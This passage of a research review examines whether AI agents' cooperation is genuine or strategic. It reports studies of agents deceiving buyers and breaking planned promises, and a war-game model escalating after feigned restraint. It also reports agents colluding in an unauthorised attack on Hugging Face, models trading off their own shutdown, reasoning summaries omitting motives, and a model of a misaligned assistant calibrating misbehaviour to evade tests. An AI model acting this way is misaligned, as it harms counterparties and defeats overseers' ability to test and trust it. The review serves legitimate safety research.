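Models other than GPT-4o almost never cooperated when they played the games once with no further arrangements. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four mechanisms, including repetition and reputation. With repetition, the same players met again and remembered recent rounds. With reputation, players met new partners each round and saw each partner's recent history. In one version of reputation, they also saw the history of that partner's earlier partners.

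Contracts let players agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. If both accept a contract that makes a lone defector pay its victim 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the victim with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

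Mediation lets players hand their decisions to a third party whose rule they know in advance. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and a player gains nothing by refusing. The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which one to use.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates fully. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. They could not calculate that column for reputation.

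| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, but in practice contracts and mediation did best in the mixed population, partly because one well-designed proposal was often enough for everyone. Mediation did worse than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. After selection, repetition did about as well as contracts and mediation.

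The weak results for reputation suggest that a public registry may not produce cooperation by itself. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and cooperation fell further when the models were given more history. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. But each history covered only three rounds, so we can infer little from this result about the long records a registry could hold.

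Contracts didn't always share the gains fairly. In the mixed population, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The trust game, which is closest to Alice's problem, was the hardest to write a contract for. Claude's proposals made cooperation a stable outcome 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models' proposals.

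### Breaches that leave no trace

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts under ideal conditions. The games had only a few possible moves, and the software detected every move and transferred the payments automatically. In terms of the bond calculation, the chance of detection was 100 per cent, and nobody could dispute what counted as a breach.

The small firm with the messy database is in a harder position. It can check whether the records come back clean, so a modest bond could guarantee the quality of the work. But if the other agent secretly copies the data and sells it, the firm may never find out. Suppose the copy is worth $10,000 and the chance of tracing the leak is 2 per cent. To deter the theft, the bond would have to exceed $500,000, which is far too much for a data-cleaning job.

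Some breaches are also hard to define. A contract can forbid selling the data, but the agent could comply and still use it to train a model or mention a customer's habits to another client. The firm can't list every harmful use in advance, and a vague clause such as "act in the client's interest" gives the judge more room for error. A stake also penalizes the agent only after the damage is done, and it doesn't deter an attacker that is willing to lose the money.

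Defenders of stakes can accept all this and still argue that disposition matters less where breaches are clear and easy to detect. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" because it aims at cooperation even among agents that care only about themselves. In their games, the models mostly explained their choices by self-interest. If a bond makes honesty the better choice even for a thief, Alice can deal with the company without knowing whether it is a thief. Beckert cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that hostages may be the only way for enemies who distrust each other to strike a bargain.

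This reply is persuasive for ordinary commercial promises, such as delivering a file on time or returning a sum of money. Where breaches are hard to detect, the firm can sometimes restrict the agent instead. It could replace customers' names with codes before sending the database, or let the agent work only on the firm's own computers with no outside connection. These measures limit what the agent can steal, but they make some jobs impossible. An agent that has to contact the customers needs their names, and once it has them, the firm depends on what the agent does when nobody can check.

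## Whether AI agents display cooperation strategically

The more common mimics are, the more Alice needs these safeguards. The earlier example assumed that one company in ten would cooperate until a deal was big enough to be worth betraying. Researchers have run many experiments in which language models could behave this way, and a public registry of agents now shows how real operators treat a rating system.

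These studies measure different things. Some find that agents cooperate more when it benefits them, such as when others are watching. Most people and companies do the same, and it doesn't mean they plan to cheat. Other studies find that agents write down plans to win trust and abuse it, which they may or may not carry out. Still others find that a partner lost something by relying on an agent, which can happen without any plan. The mimic that threatens Alice cooperates when it benefits from doing so, plans to abuse her trust, and causes her a loss when she relies on it.

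### A market where sellers can cheat

Dishonest sellers knew how to abuse reputation systems long before AI agents existed. They can serve small customers well and then cheat a large one, as three men tried to do with a fake painting on eBay. They can cheat while they are too new to have ratings, or before bad ratings become public. They can also abandon a name with bad ratings and register another, or cheat their last customers before leaving the market.

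In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would use these tricks without being told to. Their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, sellers decided what to make and how to describe it. A high-quality item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a low-quality item as high-quality made a profit of $6 instead of $4, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then give the seller a thumbs up or thumbs down.

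The researchers also interviewed the sellers in every round and kept the interviews out of the sellers' memories. Each question described an opportunity and offered two answers, one exploitative and one not. The table shows how often sellers chose the exploitative answer, averaged over five runs.

| Opportunity | Exploitative answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The market is about to close for good | Sell low quality in the last round | 100% |
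| Bad reviews have ruined the seller's name | Start again under a new identity | 63.4% |
| The seller is new and has no ratings | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing | 43.4% |
| A high reputation would help the seller | Cut prices to build one quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear after a delay | Cheat before the bad ratings appear | 16.2% |

In every round, every seller said it would exploit the end of the market. But the question asked it to imagine that this was the last round, and the exploitative answer included a reason for choosing it. The result shows that GPT-4o accepts cheating at the end when a question suggests it, not that sellers spent the earlier rounds preparing to cheat. The answer closest to a plan to cooperate now and cheat later was to build a reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later", and sellers chose it less than a quarter of the time. They couldn't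 have carried out that plan in this market anyway, because prices were fixed.

In these runs, the sellers described low-quality goods as high-quality in 26.2 per cent of their listings. They also reset their identities 10.6 times per run, using a function the market provided. When they explained their decisions to mislabel goods, they wrote more about deception in rounds 8 to 10 than in earlier rounds.

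Yet the sellers cheated much less than they would have if they had cared only about profit. Buyers had enough money to buy every item on sale, and did so whatever the seller's ratings, so a bad reputation did not reduce sales. A seller maximising profit would have listed nine fakes per round and made $54, compared with $16 from four honest high-quality items. Ten such sellers would have made $5,400 over a run. In a separate set of runs with ratings as the only safeguard, the GPT-4o sellers made $1,234 between them, and about 13 per cent of their sales were deceptive.

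### What a forfeitable warrant changed

Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a warrant to a listing advertised as high quality by depositing $8. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the warrant and collect the deposit. A seller who cheated on a warranted item therefore lost a net $2 if the buyer challenged it. Honesty paid better as long as buyers challenged more than a quarter of the low-quality items sold under warrant.

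| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell by more than two thirds, and both sides of the market earned more. With ratings only, the sellers' reasoning was often about repairing a damaged reputation, but with warrants it was more about product quality and truthful advertising.

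The deposit can't fully explain this improvement. Warrants were optional and buyers bought everything anyway, so a seller could have left the warrant off and cheated at no cost. The sellers may have expected buyers to avoid items without a warrant. Their instructions also described the penalties for misleading buyers, which may have been enough to make them think about honesty.

In further runs, Lei and colleagues posted notices to the sellers about higher platform fees, competitors' price cuts or a loan payment due in a week. The table shows deceptive sales per run.

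| Notice | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors' price cuts | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants nearly eliminated deception after two of the notices but made little difference after the news of price cuts. Deceptive sales in all of these conditions were well below the 45.8 in the market without notices, possibly because sellers could also talk to each other in these runs, so it is unclear whether financial pressure made the sellers less honest. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely between them.

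GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is several generations old. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games, it cooperated more often than the newer models, which almost never cooperated. A market of current models might therefore contain more cheating, and the warrant might matter more.

### Promises that agents planned to break

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) tested the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. Each group played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. By comparing the plan, announcement and action, the researchers could see whether an agent that broke its word had planned to do so.

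In one game, five diners agree to split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gains 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gains 2. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each. The table shows how often agents broke their promises when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
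|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if under half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing in a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Waiting for someone else to volunteer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Paying into a common fund | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| A joint project limited by the least effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

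No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude kept all its promises in the joint project, where everyone benefits from matching the others' efforts, but broke most of its promises in the volunteering game. Where agents broke promises most often, they had usually planned to. For example, in nearly all the broken promises in GPT-5.2's restaurant games, the agent did what it had privately planned. This was true of only 4.5 per cent in its volunteering games, so most of the agents that broke promises there seem to have changed their minds after hearing the others.

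Agents sometimes break their word by cooperating more than they said they would. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, almost the full reward for cooperation.

Agents can also become more honest, and trust each other more, without becoming more cooperative. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models began by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one about 90 per cent of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully saying they would order the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, although all of them still ordered the expensive dish every time.

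In other mixed groups, agents did exploit a partner's trust. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, and they earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others promised to, while the others ordered the expensive one whatever Llama said. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all their promises. However, the result depended on the mix of agents, since two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than the others.

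These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The exploiters broke their promises from the start instead of building trust first, and Llama kept believing them. An agent that kept even a simple track record would have noticed, so these exploiters are much easier to detect than the patient mimic.

### Cooperation with and without an audience

If agents cooperate only for their reputation, they should stop when nobody will find out. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SODE* with five small open models playing one-round prisoner's dilemmas against strangers. They told a model either that future partners would see its choice or that the choice was anonymous.

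The three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often in public than in private. The other two models, which had ordinary training in following instructions, cooperated 3.9 points more often in public. A perfect mimic would always cooperate in public and never in private, a difference of 100 points. The partner's reputation mattered more than the audience. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with well-rated partners than with badly rated ones, and the other models 37 points more often.

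When their choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the highest score, +5, than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models take advantage of very trustworthy partners when doing so won't affect their own reputation. The difference was small, though, and larger models may behave differently.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, used larger models and a longer game. Groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 decided in each of ten rounds how much of their wealth to put into a common fund. The game tripled the fund and divided it equally, so each token an agent contributed returned only 0.3 tokens to it. Agents in public groups saw what each member had given, while those in anonymous groups saw only the average. Some groups also contained one or two simple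 programs that always gave everything.

In private groups with no added programs, contributions fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round. Making contributions public cancelled this decline, and adding one generous program had almost the same effect. But agents in the public groups also had more information about each other, so some of the difference may come from agents responding to what others did rather than from concern about how they looked to others.

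GPT-4.1 usually gave less than it expected the others to give, but in public groups with two generous programs, it gave more than it expected of them. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon effect" and attribute it to sycophancy, a tendency of language models to seek approval. They then had every agent play once more with nine strangers and no generous programs. Having been in a generous group before made no significant difference overall, and GPT-4.1 mostly kept its tokens.

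The one exception doesn't fit the idea that GPT-4.1 was only pretending. The GPT-4.1 agents that came from public groups with two generous programs kept giving more in the final game, by an estimated two tokens out of ten. An agent that was generous only for show should have stopped in that game, because there were no later rounds in which generosity could benefit it.

### Betrayal late in the game

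A selfish agent has the most reason to stop cooperating when the game is about to end or the prize is unusually large. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation between language models collapsed in the last rounds of a ten-round game, as the agents converged on similar uncooperative choices. But 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes tests in which OpenAI's models were much less likely to defect near the end and became more forgiving in the final rounds.

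The closest example of an agent that feigns cooperation while waiting to defect comes from a war game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models managed simulated nuclear crises and announced an intended action before each move. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 did less than it had threatened for 18 turns, then launched an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn.

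An opponent that judged either model by its early record would have been badly wrong. *AI Arms and Influence* describes Claude's early reliability as a deliberate effort to build trust. The same moves could come from a model that was sincere at first and became more aggressive as the crisis got worse. Both cases would be equally dangerous to an opponent, but only the deliberate effort to build trust is strategic cooperation.

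### Role-play, prompts and incentives

The experiments gave models strong reasons to behave ruthlessly. Lei and colleagues told each seller that profit was its "sole objective". Shi and colleagues told agents to maximise their payoff and asked them separately what they planned to do and what they would announce, which could suggest to them that the two might differ. They also warn that a private plan is generated text too, and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. *So Long Sucker*, a LessWrong post, describes 162 matches between four models in a game that nobody can win without betraying an ally, so a betrayal there mainly shows that the model understood the rules.

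Models may also be role-playing. Their training data contain many stories about deceptive generals and traders, and a prompt that describes a similar situation may lead a model to imitate them. The same model might never act this way during a routine task such as cleaning a database.

Small changes in the wording of instructions can also affect how a model cooperates. Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding models that the best move in a single round might not give the highest total score. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B had cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones, and after the change the difference was 80 points. A cooperation rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold for the same model under different ones.

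Some of these distinctions make no difference to Alice. A company that wants her savings can give its assistant the same instructions that the experimenters gave, and a model that is only playing a thief still takes the $150,000. The experiments show that current models will plan and carry out a deception when told to maximise their payoff. A dishonest operator may therefore need no special training to make an ordinary model cheat, although these results offer less evidence of models that complete many honest deals before cheating.

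The explanations do matter for estimating how common mimics are. Alice's large deal was worth accepting only if mimics made up less than about 3.7 per cent of companies. Many of the rates above are far higher, but they come from games in which agents gained by cheating and had instructions that favoured it. They can't be used as the share of mimics among agents that do ordinary commercial work. That share depends largely on what operators ask their agents to do.

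### Ratings for less than a cent

There is direct evidence about operators on ERC-8004, the registry where the small firm might look for its data cleaner. Xiong and colleagues collected all the ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by rating from a new account. Raters also don't have to show that they have used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

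Faking or ruining an agent's reputation costs very little. Submitting a rating cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, and a single top rating was enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating, so one rating can ruin even a well-established average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

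To find coordinated raters, Xiong and colleagues traced the first money each rater's account received and flagged raters whose money came from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
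| Rated agents that keep any rating without them | 1,312 of 1,559 | 954 of 4,310 | 3,770 of 28,592 |

Across the three blockchains, only about 18 per cent of rated agents would have any ratings left if the registry removed the flagged ones. A shared source of money doesn't prove fraud, since a legitimate platform might open accounts for its users. But the largest flagged groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than the opinions of separate customers. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

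This is evidence that operators game ratings, but not that models feign cooperation. An agent with a hundred fake ratings may never have done a job, and the data don't show whether a person, a simple script or a language model submitted them. Either way, a mimic can buy a good rating as easily as an honest agent can earn one, so the rating has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the firm learns little from it. The firm would learn more by giving the unfamiliar agent a small job, because the agent would at least have to do the work.

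## Whether better tests of conduct can reveal motives

Fake ratings are not evidence of how an agent behaves, and even a genuine record usually covers only ordinary jobs. Defenders of behavioural evidence see this as a sampling problem. The non-identifiability theorem applies only to hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything the observer sees, so a tester should look for situations in which their predictions differ.

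Suppose the company has always returned Alice's money. It may want good ratings or more business from her, or it may care about its clients. In ordinary deals, it would act the same way with any of these motives. If Alice convinced the company that nobody would ever see her rating, it would lose the first reason to be honest. If she also told it that she was about to close her account, it would lose the second. She would have to make these changes separately to learn which one mattered. *Social Priors* (2026) uses this method on language models, giving them versions of the same task that differ only in who benefits, such as a user, the model itself or nobody.

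### One behaviour, several explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on very difficult cybersecurity problems. It meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents ran experiments to collect information for the others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own results.

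Some of these agents described their actions as altruistic and noted that they would gain nothing. But many volunteers had little to lose, because they were near the end of their budgets or expected the grader to disqualify them anyway. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent whose result could still count weighed the risk to itself and called off its experiment. Others gave in to pressure, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective".

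Training may also have played a part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the unauthorised collaboration grew out of training in which agents worked together. A LessWrong post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, guesses that OpenAI had rewarded agents for their group's total score, so an agent could be rewarded for sacrificing its own score. Another, *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, argued that selfish agents would all gain from committing to such sacrifices before they knew which of them would have to make one. This argument was largely withdrawn after a commenter pointed out that common training methods tend to produce agents that don't keep such commitments.

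The agents' stated reasons don't establish their motives. An AI classifier read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and could assign several motives to each. It labeled 97 as interested in how the grader worked and 21 as wanting to help or repay peers. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and the labels cover motives for joining the attack, not for the costly experiments.

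The explanations do predict different conduct in other situations. A commenter on the post about group rewards points out that agents trained with such rewards should sacrifice more when the group stands to gain more, whereas agents that follow instructions should sacrifice more when others press them. The transcripts contain examples of both. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) suggests another comparison. An agent that cares about its copies should keep helping them even when their rewards conflict with its own, but an agent that helps copies because they share its goals should stop.

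### What each change can show

Perrault and Wilder model an agent's choice as the result of self-regarding and other-regarding motives. An action can serve the agent directly, for example by earning it money, or indirectly, by winning a favour later or strengthening a partner that shares its goals. The agent may also value the other agent's success for its own sake.

They draw these influences as a causal diagram, with arrows leading from the things a tester can change to the agent's choice. A tester can change the payoffs, the conditions that make cooperation worthwhile (such as a reputation system), or what the agent believes about its partner. The difficulty is that a change may reach the choice by several routes. If an agent gives up money so that another earns more, it may care about the other or expect something in return, and varying the sum does not separate the two. Perrault and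 Wilder propose four changes that can help:

| What the tester changes | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit the agent can expect in return | Whether future partners will see its choice | If conduct changes, self-interest plays a part | Whether the agent also cares about others |
| The kind of reward | The other gets tasks it prefers instead of money | A sacrifice in a one-off meeting suggests concern for the other | Whether the agent saw some hidden use in the reward |
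| How close the other seems, but not how useful it is | Calling an identical copy a "continuation" or a "fork" | If conduct changes, concern for the other plays a part | Anything, if conduct stays the same |
| How useful the other is | Whether it has similar goals | If conduct stays the same, self-interest probably plays no part | Which motive is responsible, if conduct changes |

Each inference depends on an assumption. The first fails if publicity also makes the agent care more about its partner, and the last fails if the two motives change by equal amounts in opposite directions. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several tests that rely on different assumptions. The second test also assumes that models have preferences about their work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) supports this assumption. It studied 20 models that had to perform the tasks they chose, and found that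 their preferences were similar.

### Paying to stay switched on

Perrault and Wilder tried their method on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They told each model in a prompt that it was one of many instances on a platform, and that each instance had its own balance of credits, worth about a dollar apiece. An instance earned credits by completing tasks and paid 10 credits per round for computing. If its balance fell below zero, the platform would shut it down permanently. The model then chose between two packages, each of which set the work and pay for itself and another instance.

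| What the choice tests | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing credits | The other earns 40 | The model earns a sum that the researchers varied |
| Accepting its own shutdown | The model earns 1 and survives | The model shuts down and the other earns 10,000 |
| Accepting the other's shutdown | The other earns 1 and survives | The other shuts down and the model earns 100 |
| Giving up preferred tasks | The model keeps the work it prefers | The model takes less of it so that the other gets more |

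The researchers described the other instance in seven ways. In three, it was the model's own continuation, a fork, or the same model with a different history. In the other four, it was a different model, with no further details, with similar goals, with similar capabilities, or with a habit of spending spare resources on video games. "Continuation" and "fork" differed only in wording, since both meant an exact copy with the same memory.

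The other instance would not learn of the choice in the private condition, while future partners could see it in the public condition. In a third condition, the model was told that it was in an evaluation used for training and that its reward would be its credits averaged over many runs. Copies that cooperated with each other could do well under that rule.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed mixed motives. In private, it valued a credit for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as one for itself, and valued credits for other partners less. It often accepted its own shutdown to enrich a continuation, but almost never did so for a fork. It also gave up preferred tasks for a continuation about half the time, more often than for any other partner. When its choices were public, it was more generous with credits and tasks, which suggests that it considered its reputation. Publicity did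 not make it more willing to accept its own shutdown or less willing to accept its partner's.

GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It was somewhat reluctant to let any partner shut down, both in public and in private, but it gave unfamiliar models more credits and preferred tasks when others could see. Both models became much less cooperative when told about the averaged reward.

Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone in private. It valued credits for others as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown to save or enrich a partner, and nearly always took less attractive work so that its partner could have better work. The main exception was the model that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Making its choices public changed little. Under the averaged reward, however, it favoured copies of itself over other models when sharing credits, and became more willing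 to let copies shut down if this earned more credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as an attempt to maximise the total earned by models like itself. Fable refused to choose in 43 of 48 trials in one public condition, so there is little evidence from that condition.

The researchers conclude that Fable's cooperation was mostly not a means to further benefit, and that GPT-5.6 Sol cared about partners it saw as close to itself. The second conclusion depends on what "continuation" means to the model. If the model treats a continuation as its own future self, accepting shutdown to give that self 10,000 credits could be selfish. The private condition has a similar weakness because it hid the choice from the other instance but not from the researchers. A model that wanted to impress them would have behaved well in both conditions.

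### When the reasoning leaves out the motive

Perrault and Wilder also examined whether the models' written reasoning revealed these motives. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label each response, for example by whether it mentioned reputation, and agreed with its labels in 90 per cent of the 50 cases they checked by hand. They then calculated how much of each change in conduct came from responses that mentioned the relevant motive.

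For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning was available, most of the change usually came from such responses. But GLM also treated the video-game player differently when allocating preferred tasks, without clearly giving the habit as the reason. For the other two models, the researchers could see only summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries understated several changes or left them out almost entirely. Fable's were more informative but still missed some. A tester who relied only on what the models wrote would therefore have missed some of their motives.

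The researchers also looked for responses that referred to the situation as a test or simulation:

| Model | Private | Public | Told it was an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 1% across all conditions | | |

The last column shows that a model may know it is in a test without mentioning it, so these figures are minimums. Perrault and Wilder expect capable models to recognise such an artificial setting. They also warn that small changes in the task can dramatically change how current models behave. They offer the experiment mainly as a method for studying future agents with more stable dispositions.

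### Testing one property at a time

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of agent properties, Tilli gives several reasons not to run more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Simple games leave out too much, but in complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. The training data probably includes descriptions of the famous games, so models may recognise them as tests. Some models cooperate because they are bad at pursuing goals, and their cooperation could give false reassurance about later models that pursue goals better.

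Models also react to details that should not matter. Kundu and colleagues found that some cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Three cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Their cooperation did not necessarily come from kindness, since all the models gave weight in their reasoning to maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the common good.

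Tilli's alternative is to test each property, such as altruism or concern for reputation, with many different tasks. Using many tasks makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording, and some of the tasks may be harder to recognise as tests. Other experiments would establish how each property affects how agents interact. The approach depends on choosing and defining the properties well, so Tilli would still use simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted. Perrault and Wilder's experiment follows much of this advice by separating concern for others from concern for reputation, but an agent could still recognise it as a test.

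*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents fail to cooperate because they are unwilling or because they lack skill. Each agent in a group of ten had tasks that required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. In some runs, software made all the requests, so a low score suggested that agents were withholding information. In others, software answered all the requests, so a low score suggested that agents were bad at asking for information or submitting work. The table gives each group's output as a percentage of what perfect play would achieve.

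| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |

The groups running on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly, but for opposite reasons. Flash shared information readily but used it poorly, whereas o3 could do the work but often didn't share. A small payment for sharing helped models that withheld information, while explicit instructions helped those that lacked skill. However, the results don't perfectly separate withholding from lack of skill. When nothing was automated, o3-mini truthfully answered about 95 per cent of requests, so its low score in the second column may be partly because it couldn't handle so many automatic requests.

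### Agents that reason about the test

All these designs become less reliable if the agent adapts to the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and, if the assistant passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has an even chance of being misaligned, meaning that it wants to insert security flaws.

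If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw 1 per cent of the time whatever the situation, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the assistant was misaligned would be lower than 1 to 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognised the tests would pass them all and insert flaws afterwards.

Now suppose that it can't tell tests from real use, and that it gains only from inserting flaws. It must choose one rate of misbehaviour, *p*, for both. Its expected number of successful flaws is the chance of passing every test multiplied by the number of flaws it would then insert:

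(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × *p*.

This is highest when *p* is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws. An aligned assistant always passes, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.37, or about 2.7. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would misbehave less often, so this ratio would barely change, but the expected number of flaws after a pass would fall from ten to one. Realistic tests can therefore reduce harm even when they reveal little about motives. If the assistant values each honest use at more than about a thousandth of a successful flaw, it does best by never misbehaving.

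Real agents may get occasional clues about whether they are being tested. If real use often contains a sign that could never appear in a test, a misaligned agent can behave perfectly until it sees that sign, and more tests won't expose it. If instead only tests contain signs that give them away, the agent may misbehave when those signs are absent, so a test realistic enough to lack them can catch it. Testers also have to recognise harm, and an agent may choose misconduct that looks like an honest mistake or that nobody notices.

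Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues don't know whether realistic tests will become easier or harder to build, because more capable AI can help both create and detect simulations. In a similar contest in cybersecurity, antivirus companies set up decoy computers, virus writers program their viruses to distinguish decoys from real targets, and the companies respond with better decoys.

### Probing a stranger

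Alice's agent has far less control over the company than a researcher has over a model. It can change the size of a job, say that no more work will follow, or promise not to leave a rating, but the company may not believe these statements and will remember earlier probes. The agent would also need about 290 trials in each condition to detect the 11.6-point difference that Jung and colleagues found between public and private cooperation, assuming cooperation rates near one half, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing the difference. One private trial would expose a perfect mimic, but the agent would have to observe it without the company realising.

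A developer or auditor with a copy of the other agent can test it better, because they can erase the copy's memory and run hundreds of trials. They could then publish the results for others to use, but the results apply only to the model and instructions tested. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

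A probe in a live encounter is most useful when the other agent fails it. If a cooperative company always passes, one failure shows that the company is not cooperative, while a pass may mean only that a mimic recognised the probe. Suppose a mimic recognises 80 per cent of probes and betrays Alice in the rest. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so five passes are enough to raise her odds from 6 to 1 to the 16 to 1 she needs for the large deal. If the mimic recognises 95 per cent, she needs 20 passes. These figures assume that the probes are independent, but a mimic that recognises one will probably recognise others like it.

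The small firm with the messy database can build a fairly good probe by sending a database of invented customers, whose email addresses it monitors, before handing over its real data. If advertisements arrive at those addresses, the firm knows that someone leaked the data, and no real customer has been harmed. A careful thief might notice that the customers don't exist, or wait for a more valuable database. A probe is harder for Alice, because the company could distinguish it from the large deal unless she put the $400,000 at risk.

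## Whether a model's internals and reasoning are better evidence

If Alice's agent can't stage a convincing test of the large deal, it might look inside the company's assistant. The theory of program equilibrium assumes that agents can read each other's rules. But a language model's behavior depends largely on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can yet tell from them how the model will treat a client. Researchers therefore study the model while it works, by measuring the activity inside the network or reading the reasoning that the model writes before it acts.

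### How an activation probe works

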